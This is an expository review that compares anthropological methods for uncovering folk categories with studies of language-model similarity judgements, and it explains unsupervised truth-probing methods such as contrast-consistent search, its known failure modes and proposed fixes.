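Most chatbots go through instruction tuning, which is further training on sample requests and good answers. It turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions, and it also seems to bring the model's similarity judgements closer to people's.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models. Each model answered 35,000 triads about 128 THINGS objects, and the researchers compared the map from its answers with the human one. Instruction tuning predicted agreement with people better than anything else they examined. Larger models also agreed more with people, but parameter count had no clear effect once the researchers allowed for the other differences between models. Instruction tuning had the same effect when they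 replaced the objects with 213 emotion words.

More capable models did not always agree more closely with people. GPT-5.4, included as a reference point, agreed with people less than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText did notably well, although it is only a fixed list of numbers for each word, learned from the words that appear near it in text.

A model without instruction tuning may do badly on triads because it doesn't follow the question, regardless of the distinctions it draws internally. Written answers alone can't rule this out, so we also need to look at its activations.

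In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 2,539 word triads. For each triad, at least 17 people had said which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Linhardt and colleagues fed each model the words one at a time and checked which of the two produced activations more like those of the third. They also asked the instruction-tuned models directly which word was closer. The table gives the share of triads on which some of these models matched the human majority. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average person scored 0.82.

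| Model | Activations | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The smallest models' activations were about as human-like as those of the largest models, but their written answers were no better than guesses. A researcher who relied on those answers would conclude that the smallest models had no sensible categories.

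Instruction tuning also changed the activations in some families. Scores rose from about 0.67 to 0.79 for the Qwen models and from 0.59 to 0.78 for one Minitron model, but hardly moved for Llama models. So instruction tuning can do more than teach a model to follow the question. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the tuned models received each word inside a chat message and the others received the word alone. The activation scores also come from whichever layer best matched human judgments. They can reasonably show whether human-like similarities exist anywhere in a model, but they are poor evidence of which similarities the model relies on.

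The title *Cat, Rat, Meow* comes from a triad in which most people said *cat* was closer to *meow*, but it was closer to *rat* in the activations of all 17 models without instruction tuning. People also matched *dryer* with *lint*, while the models matched it with *dishwasher*. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes group words by association where models group them by type, though they base this on a handful of examples.

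### Robins, penguins and birds

With triads, the researcher has to infer the groups from the choices. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found the groups more directly. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s and extracted each item's representation from more than 40 models. They then used a standard clustering program to divide the items into as many groups as people had used.

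The groups matched the human categories fairly well. On a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, and word lists older than BERT did about as well as the newer models.

The models did much worse on typicality. People think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and the psychologists had collected such ratings for every category. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close their representations were to that of the category name, such as *robin* to *bird*, and compared the ranking with people's. The correlation was below 0.15 for most chatbot-style models but reached 0.38 for BERT. Layers that best separated the categories were generally worse at ranking the members within them.

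This looks like a real difference between the model's scheme and the human one, with similar category boundaries but different internal structure. It could also come partly from the measure. A model might represent which birds are typical in some form other than closeness to the word *bird*, and this test would miss that. The similarity in boundaries also calls for caution, because Shani and colleagues set the number of groups, and the program might otherwise have produced a different number.

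They also report that the models' groups are more efficient than human categories, on a score that combines the number of bits needed to specify an item with the spread of items within each group. They see this as a sign that models compress while people preserve nuance. But the clustering program minimises that same spread, so its groups were likely to score well.

### How much comes from the training text?

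The rough groups must come largely from text. Shani and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B through its training and found that its agreement with human categories rose from near zero to 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, when it was only learning to predict words. Older word embeddings do about as well, so the way people use nouns seems to be enough to group robins with sparrows and chairs with tables.

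It is harder to trace any particular piece of category knowledge to particular sentences. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tried this with two families of models whose training text is public, Pythia and OLMo 3. They used 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and *fast*. For each pair, they measured how readily a model continues a phrase with the feature:

*G* = log P(feature) − log P(most likely next word)

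The closer *G* is to zero, the more likely the model rates the feature. If a model correctly represents when airplanes are fast, *G* should be highest for "airplanes with strong engines are". It should be lower, and about equal, for "airplanes are" and "red airplanes are", lower still for "airplanes with broken engines are", and lowest for "slow airplanes are".

Larger models were better at treating red airplanes like any others but worse at raising their expectations for strong engines, a comparison they got right only about half the time. Models of every size rarely ranked broken engines above the outright contradiction.

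Mun and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the training text, sorting up to 4,000 excerpts per pair by how they expressed the link between the category and the feature. Only two correlations with success remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and both were weak. In the largest Pythia model, success correlated at 0.13 with how often the category and the feature appeared together compared with chance, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. In the largest OLMo model, success correlated at 0.16 with the share of excerpts that gave a reason for the feature, such as a constant supply of charcoal keeping the ovens hot.

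This means we can predict little about how a model will handle airplanes by counting the sentences about airplanes in its training text. All of these models' knowledge came from text, but some of what they knew about airplanes may have come from sentences about other vehicles, or about engines.

To test cause and effect, Mun and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on children's stories with two invented categories added, *valins*, who are poor, and *pezzdens*, which are fast. When the text only repeated these bare statements, the model kept the feature across irrelevant contexts 90% of the time, but a context that should have strengthened the link did so only 3% of the time. Text that gave reasons for the feature's presence or absence raised the 3% to 62% but cut the 90% to 35%. A mixture of all the kinds of sentence did best overall, though it satisfied only 51% of the comparisons.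 The exact numbers are weak evidence because they come from two invented words and one tiny model. The large difference between repetition and reasons is more convincing, and it suggests that a model's categories depend on how people write about things as well as on what they say.

### The model's distinctions or a typical person's

In all the triad studies, the items already largely reflected human categories. Every object in THINGS has an English noun, so a grouping that cuts across English nouns could hardly appear. Studdiford and colleagues chose their 128 objects to vary in familiarity, artificiality, animacy and size, which makes those four distinctions easy to find. None of the item sets could have shown whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

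The wording of the instruction matters. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 46 roughly spherical objects, 21 of them fruit or vegetables and 25 man-made. Size and kind were unrelated, so a grape could go with a marble by size or with a pumpkin by kind. The study asked the models to match the objects by size, by kind, or just by similarity. When asked only about similarity, the models matched strongly by kind and hardly at all by size. We don't know whether people would do the same, because the human participants got only the size and kind instructions.

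Du and colleagues think the wording of their prompts made little difference to their conclusions, but they also propose bringing models closer to people by writing prompts that stress attributes such as "red". Linhardt and colleagues had to add instructions to the question that people had answered. With the original wording, most models scored around zero because their replies didn't fit the expected format.

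A subtler problem is that a model may answer as a typical person would, whatever distinctions it uses the rest of the time. Human informants do this too when they tell a visitor what people generally say. A language model has even more reason to, because it learned first to predict human writing and then, through instruction tuning, to give the kind of answers people want. Instruction tuning is also the best predictor of a model's agreement with people on triads. When the model's own distinctions and a typical person's lead to the same choices, researchers can't tell from triads which distinctions the model used, however many triads they run.

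Triads are more useful when a model's own similarities and imitation of people would lead to different choices. If a model's activations put *cat* closer to *rat* than to *meow*, but its written answer pairs *cat* with *meow*, the answer doesn't come straight from that similarity. Du and colleagues have some evidence of this kind, from 48 objects. The written choices of Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images, correlated at 0.70 with people's choices and at only 0.38 with similarities in its own activations. However, those activations came from the part of the model that processes images, which runs before the language part. For Llama-3.1-8B, which reads text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.55, so there is no sign that it was imitating people.

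Even a clear gap would be inconclusive, because the activation for a single word may not contain the distinctions a model uses when performing a task. Steering would be a stronger test. Suppose researchers find a direction that separates round fruit from round man-made things, and steer the model along it. If the model uses that distinction generally, steering should change both its triad choices and its behaviour in tasks that don't mention similarity, such as where it puts oranges when arranging an imaginary shop. If the direction only helps the model predict what people say in similarity tests, the shop's arrangement should stay much the same.

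Studdiford and colleagues have done the first half of this test with the round objects. They tried three ways of steering the models towards size or kind, and none worked as well as asking in the prompt. The directions they found may therefore not be the ones the models use to follow such an instruction. They measured only triad choices, so the second half of the test, on behaviour outside the triads, would need a different experiment.

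## Tzeltal plants, colour chips and contrast sets

In all the triad studies, researchers chose the items. Anthropologists who studied plant names in the 1960s wanted informants to supply the items as well as the groups. Several of them worked with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, in highland Chiapas, Mexico. Their main tool was the question frame, a fixed question with a gap for a word, such as "What kinds of ___ are there?" They used the answers to build a folk taxonomy, a community's own arrangement of living things into kinds and subkinds.

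### Building a taxonomy from questions

Metzger and Williams (1966), in *Some Procedures and Results in the Study of Native Categories, Tzeltal Firewood*, looked for questions that would get stable answers from at least part of the community. The procedure is easiest to follow with a small group of plants. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven (1968) list the Tzeltal names for oaks in *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies*, and a fieldworker could arrive at that list as follows.

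1. The fieldworker asks, "What kinds of *te'* are there?", *te'* being the word for tree. The informant gives a long list of names, including *hihte'*, oak.
2. The fieldworker puts each answer back into the question. "What kinds of *hihte'* are there?" brings five more names. When the informant says that a plant has no kinds, that branch is finished.
3. The fieldworker checks each link from below: "Is *sakyok* a kind of *hihte'*?" The names alone don't settle this. Three of the five contain the word *hihte'*, as "live oak" contains "oak", but *sakyok* and *likinib* do not.
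4. The fieldworker asks whether one plant can be both a *sakyok* and a *likinib*. If it can't, and the same is true of the other names, the five form a contrast set under *hihte'*.

One of the team's 50 informants put 166 names directly under *te'*. Of these, 138 had no subdivisions, and the other 28, such as oak, had between two and seven each.

The first step requires a general word to ask about, and Tzeltal has no ordinary word for "plant". Metzger and Williams reported that two compounds, literally "tree-vine" and "snake-tiger", served as words for plants and animals. Berlin and colleagues found two informants who agreed, but most of the others said tree-vine meant a forest and snake-tiger meant a few large four-legged mammals. The interviews may have encouraged some people to stretch everyday words into the general terms the next question required.

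Few anthropologists relied on frames alone. Frake told the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition that some of his early articles seemed to offer a kit that anyone could use in the field to produce an ethnography. In practice, he got his first ideas less formally and used the formal questions later to check them. Eugene Hunn, who spent nine months studying animal names in and around the Tzeltal community of Tenejapa, set the frames aside when they didn't help and tried "any line of attack which promised to lessen my doubt".

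### Two conclusions from the same plants

Once we have the taxonomy, we can compare it with botanical classification. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven did this in 1966 with 200 Tzeltal plant terms, using any term with no kinds below it as the unit of comparison. Boster reports the results, and the team's 1968 article gives an example of each outcome.

| How the Tzeltal term relates to botanical species | Share of terms | Example |
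|---|---|---|
| Under-differentiated: one term covers several species | 41% | *likinib* covers three species of oak |
| One-to-one | 34% | one kind of *hihte'* is a single species of oak |
| Over-differentiated: several terms divide one species | 25% | four terms for gourds of one species |

The three researchers concluded that Tzeltal terms do not correspond to botanical species "in any predictable way". They attributed the mismatches to how people used the plants. Crops and other useful plants tended to have several names per species, while plants of no economic importance tended to share a name.

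In 1973 they reached nearly the opposite conclusion from essentially the same data. They argued that folk classifications everywhere have a few ranks, and that you can usually tell a category's rank from the form of its name.

| Rank | English examples | Usual form of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Unique beginner | plant | often has no name |
| Life-form | tree, vine, bird | a simple name, with simply named kinds below it |
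| Generic | oak, pine, robin | a simple name, with only compound names below it, or none |
| Specific | live oak, lima bean | a modifier added to the generic name |
| Varietal | baby lima bean | a modifier added to the specific name |

The 1973 definition made the generic the unit of comparison. Under the 1966 definition, sweet corn, pop corn and dent corn are three terms that divide one species, *Zea mays*. Under the 1973 definition, they are specifics, and the generic, corn, matches the species exactly.

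A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. The 1966 percentages correspond to 82 terms that cover several species, 68 that match exactly one, and 50 that each cover part of one. Suppose the 50 name varieties of 20 species, and each of those species also has a generic name. Counting the 20 generic names instead of the 50 variety names leaves 170 terms, of which 88 match exactly one species. The share of exact matches rises from 34% to 52%, even though the data haven't changed.

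The change doesn't affect the 82 terms that cover several species, so how close the agreement looks also depends on whether we count one name for three similar oaks as a failure or a near miss. It also leaves some over-differentiation. Two of the four gourd names are a modifier plus a shared word, so the naming rules merge them. The other two are separate simple names, so the species still has three generics.

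In English, the rules also misplace some familiar animals. *Dog* is a simple name, but *hound*, *setter* and *terrier* are too, so the rules class dog as a life-form, like bird. Boster notes the same problem with cat, horse and cattle.

The generic is probably still the better unit for comparing languages, because the 1966 definition put dent corn on the same level as a whole species. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven also said that generics are the names people use most and children learn first, which someone could test without consulting a botanist. But the researchers had changed what they counted between 1966 and 1973, even though the people of Tenejapa still classified plants the same way.

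### Moths among the birds

Life-forms are harder to compare across languages than generics, because an English translation can impose English categories. Cecil Brown, an anthropologist, argued in the 1970s that languages add names for life-forms in a regular order, starting with "tree". His evidence on Sinama, a language of the southern Philippines, came from an article by Robert Randall that translated *sagbot* as "nonwoody vegetation". Brown counted the word as a name for the life-form "herbaceous plant".

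Randall and Hunn (1984), in *Do Life-Forms Evolve or Do Uses for Life?*, replied that the translation had only been a rough reminder. Informants had explained that *sagbot* could never be *kayu*, roughly "trees", because *kayu* makes good firewood and *sagbot* doesn't, which is a distinction of use more than of form. After detailed interviews with 17 speakers, Randall concluded that Sinama had no life-form for herbaceous plants and probably none for trees.

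Informants can import English categories too. When Randall asked Sinama speakers with several years of schooling to list kinds of *manuk-manuk*, many translated the word as "bird" and then asked nearby English speakers whether a bat was a bird. Several elderly people who had never been to school listed moths. This astonished Randall's educated field assistant, who then remembered a night's fishing years earlier when a moth had put out the lantern. The assistant's father had said that a *manuk-manuk* had flown into it, and the assistant, who took the word to mean a bird, had wondered how an owl could have got under the glass.

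### Does anyone have the taxonomy in mind?

Randall (1976) asked a different question in *How tall is a taxonomic tree?*, the article that Brown had used: whether people actually hold the taxonomies that anthropologists draw.

Suppose an informant says that a white pine is a kind of pine, a pine is a kind of evergreen, and evergreens are trees. A fieldworker can draw this as a four-level hierarchy, but Randall argued that the informant need not have had the whole hierarchy in mind. As Boster recounts the argument, a fieldworker could also ask what eats what, and learn that chickens eat worms, humans eat chickens and worms eat humans. We wouldn't conclude that the informant had a concept of trophic levels, the steps into which ecologists divide a food chain. The eating answers also form a circle, so they couldn't all fit into one hierarchy.

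A true hierarchy must also be transitive, meaning that if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of C. In Boster's counterexample, people say that a scrub oak is an oak and that an oak is a tree, but they call the scrub oak a shrub. A fieldworker who asked only about neighbouring levels would classify scrub oaks as trees without learning that the informant disagreed.

People can also name things they know very little about. In *Familiarity, Vocabulary Size, and Recognition Ability in Four Semantic Domains*, Gatewood had 54 American college students make free lists of trees. Together they named 206 kinds, but they said they could recognise only 59% of the trees they had listed, compared with 99% of the hand tools. A taxonomy built from their answers would contain many kinds of tree that students knew only by name.

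Asking directly whether a scrub oak is a tree would easily fix the scrub oak problem. It wouldn't answer Randall's main point, since an informant might work out a perfectly transitive set of answers during the interview. Ellen (1986) makes the same point in *Ethnobiology, Cognition and the Structure of Prehension*, arguing that taxonomic trees result from people classifying things and are not how people store what they know.

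Frake would have conceded much of Randall's criticism. He said in 1977 that he had never strongly believed that people carry a miniature map of their culture, or that the right questions would bring it out. For him, a formal description was a way to organise what he had heard so that he knew what to check next. This justifies the frames as a fieldwork tool but gives up the claim about people's minds that Randall attacked. A better reply would be to find the same groups without asking anyone what is a kind of what.

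### Groups without names

Berlin, Breedlove and Raven had gathered evidence of that sort in the 1960s for another purpose, to find covert categories, which are groups that people recognise but have no name for. They had 166 tree names directly under *te'* and no better way to order them than alphabetically. That number also exceeded Anthony Wallace's proposed limit of 2⁶ = 64 terms, which he based on the idea that people could define a set of terms with at most six yes-or-no distinctions.

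The first hints came in the field, where informants helping the team collect some 10,000 specimens kept remarking that certain plants went together or were "companions". The team then wrote plant names on slips of paper and asked literate informants, in Tzeltal, "Which names group with one another?" Informants could sort the slips by any likeness they chose. They found this easy, and their groups were consistent.

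To teach the task, Berlin and colleagues had first given informants a mixture of plant and animal names, which they separated "correctly". The team also took this as evidence that Tzeltal speakers have an unnamed category of plants. This evidence is rather weak, because informants were also learning from the exercise what sort of grouping the team wanted.

The evidence for smaller groups is stronger. When sorting the vines, one informant put five together: large gourd, bottle gourd, perennial squash, squash and pumpkin. No Tzeltal word covers just these five. The informant then compared them in three more ways.

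- In a triad test covering all ten possible triads, the informant left the two gourds together every time both appeared, and did the same with squash and pumpkin. Perennial squash went with squash or pumpkin when the third plant was a gourd.
- In a folk key, the informant split the set in two, said what the difference was, and went on splitting. Hairy vines (the gourds) came apart from spiny ones (the squashes and pumpkin). Leaf colour then separated perennial squash from the other two.
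- In paired comparisons, the informant described every likeness and difference between each pair. The gourds shared five features out of six, and squash and pumpkin five out of seven. Perennial squash shared three or four out of seven with each of those two.

All three gave the same structure, with gourds on one branch and perennial squash on the other, next to a closer pair of squash and pumpkin. Ellen objects that slip-sorting and similar techniques will always yield hierarchies because they make people divide things repeatedly. This objection is fair for the key, which can produce only a hierarchy, but it doesn't apply to the triads. Ten triads with three possible answers each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets of answers. Five items can form 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 branching trees, counted the same way as the 135,135 for eight terms, and each tree predicts exactly one set of answers. Someone answering at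 random would therefore fit some tree perfectly only about once in 560 attempts.

So the informant was not answering at random, and the groups did not depend on a "kind of" question. But the triads could come out the same without a hierarchy, if the informant simply found some plants more alike than others, with the two gourds close together and the other three some way off. Hunn preferred this kind of account, in which categories are clusters in a space of perceived likeness. The results of all three tasks also came from one person, whom the team chose as an illustration and who had already put the five plants together. Berlin and colleagues report that other informants sorted the vines similarly.

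The reply to Randall therefore partly succeeds. Tzeltal speakers probably did recognise the groups, but the evidence does not show that they stored them as levels of a tree.

The groups also match botanical classification. These five plants are the only members of their botanical tribe (a rank between family and genus) that Tzeltal speakers know, and the split between gourds and squashes follows two genera. Berlin and colleagues came to believe that *te'* contained at least 30 unnamed groups. When they counted such groups, no contrast set exceeded Wallace's limit of 64 members, and most had far fewer than ten.

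Boster thinks names still leave out most of what people notice. A tree that splits two ways at every step needs 511 groups above 512 generics, and a language typically names ten of them at most. A fieldworker who asked only about names would miss at least 501 possible groups. People may not recognise all of these, but similarity judgements can show which ones they do.

Ellen doubted that anyone could demonstrate covert categories, and also objected more broadly to the interviews, since people rarely ask one another in ordinary life whether x is a kind of y. During fieldwork among the Nuaulu of eastern Indonesia, Ellen relied increasingly on listening to people talk about animals. This imposes less on informants, but a fieldworker could wait a long time to hear a particular comparison, such as one between a bottle gourd and a pumpkin.

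### Wet bamboo and dry chips

Plants come in fairly distinct kinds. Once two species have separated, they go on to differ in many features at once, so people anywhere who look closely at them are likely to notice some of the same groups. Boster contrasts this with colour, which varies continuously in hue, brightness and saturation, with no natural boundary where red should stop. If speakers of unrelated languages divide colours alike, the explanation has to lie in human vision, in what people do with colours, or in how researchers asked.

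Early reports suggested that languages divide colours differently. In 1955 Conklin described the colour terms of the Hanunóo, whose pronouns fit componential analysis neatly. Languages of the World's *Hanunoo Color Categories* summarises the scheme. Four general terms cover roughly black, white, red and green, and hundreds of more specific terms overlap beneath them. The general terms also describe wetness, dryness and freshness. A shiny, wet, brown piece of newly cut bamboo is called *malatuy*, the "green" term, rather than *marara*, the "red" one.

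Brent Berlin and Paul Kay had found the colour words of Tzeltal and Tahitian much easier to learn than such reports implied. For their 1969 study, they had students interview speakers of 20 languages in the San Francisco Bay area. The students first collected each language's basic colour terms, which are roughly its single words whose main meaning is a colour. They then showed speakers 330 coloured chips, most in a grid of 8 rows and 40 columns with similar colours side by side. Speakers marked the chips each term covered and chose its best example.

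The range of colours a term covered varied a good deal even between speakers of the same language, but the best examples fell in nearly the same places from one language to another. Berlin and Kay therefore defined each category by its best example, and found only 11 basic categories. As with the Tzeltal plants, changing the unit of comparison made languages look far more alike. Languages also seemed to acquire the categories in a set order: black and white, then red, then green and yellow in either order, then blue, then brown, then purple, pink, orange and grey.

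Under this scheme, Hanunóo is an ordinary four-term language. *Hanunoo Color Categories* calls the fit nice, and for hue it is. But the fit depends on translating *malatuy* as "green" and ignoring the bamboo example.

The grid may have influenced the answers. Similar colours lie next to one another on the chart, so a speaker marking the range of a word would naturally mark a single unbroken patch. Two separate patches would look like a mistake, and the speaker might correct it. The World Color Survey, which Berlin and Kay later ran with colleagues, dealt with this by showing the chips one at a time in random order. About 25 speakers of each of 111 languages named all 330 chips, giving over 900,000 answers.

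The survey found combinations that the theory of the time did not allow, such as a single term for yellow, green and blue. We can't tell how much of this was due to the random order, because the survey also covered many more languages. The random order applied only to naming. Speakers still chose their best examples from the full array, as Levinson (2001) points out in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*.

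Shuffling the chips also doesn't address the main objection, made by John Lucy and other critics, that the choice of chips had already determined what speakers could talk about. The chips differ only in colour. None is wet or freshly cut, so a Hanunóo speaker cannot use *malatuy* for freshness. The rule for basic terms also excludes words that mix colour with other properties. In Levinson's summary of the objection, these choices may guarantee that what researchers find "out there" looks like what they have "here".

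Speakers shown the colour chips didn't simply reproduce English categories. Eleanor Rosch found that the Dani of New Guinea had two colour terms, one with its best examples in white, red or yellow and the other in black, green or blue. Tzeltal has a term whose best example can be either green or blue. Results like these forced several revisions of Berlin and Kay's theory. The chips do limit speakers to colour, but that doesn't explain why people choosing from 330 chips kept picking nearly the same few as best examples.

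The reply is good, but Lucy and Richard Shweder argued in 1979 that the array itself favoured the 11 colours. If some chips stood out from their neighbours, people could agree on them for that reason. Kay and Chad McDaniel had offered a different explanation in 1978, based on nerve cells that respond to opposite pairs of colours, red against green and yellow against blue. Later work found that the pairs were closer to cherry against teal and chartreuse against violet. Boster concludes that the regularities have no clear physiological explanation.

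Levinson tested the theory on Rossel Island, in Papua New Guinea, where about 3,500 people live and most speak Yélî Dnye. Their main colour words are doubled nouns. The word for red doubles the name of a red parrot, and the word for white doubles the name of a white cockatoo. Levinson's results suggest that words for white, black and red come first, as Berlin and Kay claimed. But the theory said that every language's colour words should cover the whole range of colours, and Yélî Dnye's do not. The language also has no word for "colour". The usual question about how something looks is "Its body, what is it like?", and an acceptable answer might be its size or taste.

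## Finding truth in a model from contrast pairs

"Yes" and "no" form a very small contrast set, because a clear question can't have both as its answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this to look for truth in a model's activations without labelling any statement true or false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, but one of them must be.

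### How contrast-consistent search works

1. The researcher writes each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The two versions are a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?" the Yes version is true, but the method never receives that information.
2. The model processes both versions, and the researcher stores the activation at the end of each.
3. The researcher subtracts the average Yes activation from every Yes activation, and the average No activation from every No activation. Without this normalisation, the main difference within each pair would be the word at the end.
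4. A linear probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true. We can call it *p*⁺ for the Yes version and *p*⁻ for the No version. A program adjusts the probe's weights to make a loss as small as possible.
5. To answer a question, the researcher averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. A result above 0.5 counts as one answer and a result below 0.5 as the other.

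The loss for each pair is the sum of two parts:

consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Some invented outputs show what each part does.

| The probe's output | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Favours No | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
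| Rejects both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Accepts both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency loss alone by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5, or on the confidence loss alone by assigning every statement a probability of 0.

The first two rows have the same total, so the loss can't be used to distinguish Yes from No. CCS sorts the questions into two groups without identifying which group has the answer Yes. Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one. This required the correct answers, but only to make one choice per test.

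Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. It averaged 71.2% accuracy, excluding one model that had been trained on most of those sets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for supervised probes. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When they preceded each question with wrongly answered ones, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations stayed above 80%. The researchers note that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than from the model giving answers that it internally represented as false.

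All six models are now obsolete, and the four-point gain is modest. The paper mattered more for its explanation of why the method worked, which was that few other features in a model were likely to follow the same rules as truth.

### Any yes-or-no property will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can obey those rules. Take any such property, for instance whether a question contains the letter *b*, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that outputs *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its losses are

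consistency: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

confidence: min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

The probe answers "yes" to every question with a *b* in it and gets a perfect score. A second proof shows that we can turn any probe into one that gives whatever answers we like, with the same loss. This proof uses a slightly corrected confidence loss that treats numbers near 0 and near 1 alike. For example, a probe could switch between the first two rows of the table on any question without changing the loss.

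Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are limited, because a linear probe can only use what the activations contain and probably couldn't compute most arbitrary properties. As Hymes replied to Burling, the number of possible solutions matters only if they are all equally likely. Whether CCS finds truth in practice therefore depends on which solutions a model's activations make most likely.

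### Banana, Shed and Alice

To find out, Farquhar and colleagues added a second distinction that the method could detect. They made contrast pairs that called film reviews positive or negative, and ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They ended each prompt with a random word, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They then fitted CCS 50 times from different starting weights.

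On the original prompts, the probes usually identified whether a review was positive. With the added words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes perfectly separated the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts. Supervised probes could still read the sentiment of the reviews, so the activations still contained that information.

This result is puzzling at first, because both versions of a pair end in the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain it in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* by noting that models also seem to represent combinations of features. Suppose one direction is high for "positive" with Banana and for "negative" with Shed, and low for the other two combinations. The positive version then scores high and the negative version low in every Banana pair, and the reverse happens in every Shed pair. These scores are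 confident and opposite, as CCS requires. Normalisation doesn't remove the direction, because half of the positive versions score high on it and half score low.

Real text rarely has words like "Banana" and "Shed" added to it, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested an opinion as the distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes mostly recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was weaker and became clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

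The prompt contained the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once for Alice and once for the answer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the two words matched, rather than Alice's beliefs.

Another experiment avoided this problem. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and worked examples showed that Alice, who dislikes capitalism, gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company. Alice expressed no view on the text itself. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. This is better evidence that a probe can pick up a character's point of view, but the effect is less robust. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right topic, as did all the methods on the instruction-tuned model. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in three other models.

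The choice of prompt affected the probes' accuracy even without a deliberate distraction. On questions about common misconceptions, probes fitted to Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt told a fictional Professor Smith to take each question literally and avoid popular myths. If the probes measured the model's knowledge, these instructions shouldn't matter much. A researcher could pick the prompt that gives the best accuracy, but measuring accuracy requires the labels that the method was supposed to do without.

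### Why a plain method does almost as well

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, without using any logical constraints. Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between the Yes and No activations and split the questions at zero along that direction. Its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answer to a question more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

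Laurito and colleagues show why. Let *X* be the position of a Yes activation along some direction and *Y* the position of its No partner. After normalisation both average zero, so the variance that PCA maximises is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*)

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when activations lie far from zero, which is what makes a probe confident. The last term adds to the total when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which is what makes a probe consistent. A direction that separates the two versions widely will therefore tend to do well on both of Burns and colleagues' losses, whatever it represents.

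According to the salience objection, CCS finds the most salient difference between the Yes and No versions, meaning the one that accounts for the most variation in the data. That difference is sometimes truth. In the invented chatbot example, the overseer's probe could track approval instead of truth because the labels fitted both. Without labels, CCS could track any property that separates the two versions.

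### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever differs between the versions and leaves what they share, such as Banana. They then use a clustering program to group the pairs by these averages, and normalise within each group instead of over the whole dataset. In the Banana group, every positive version is high on the combined direction, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The difference between true and false remains because each group contains both true and false positive versions.

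The table shows the accuracy for Mistral-7B on film reviews. The supervised probes reached 0.94 with the random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The repair works well when the distraction divides the data into clear groups. It made no difference with the professor prompt, because the whole dataset shared the same prompt and there was nothing to cluster. With either kind of normalisation, PCA scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with the professor prompt. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method can't separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates.

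### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach and left the activations alone. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The model sees all the examples but one with their labels attached, and then predicts the label of the one left out. Doing this for every example gives the mutual predictability:

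*M* = Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

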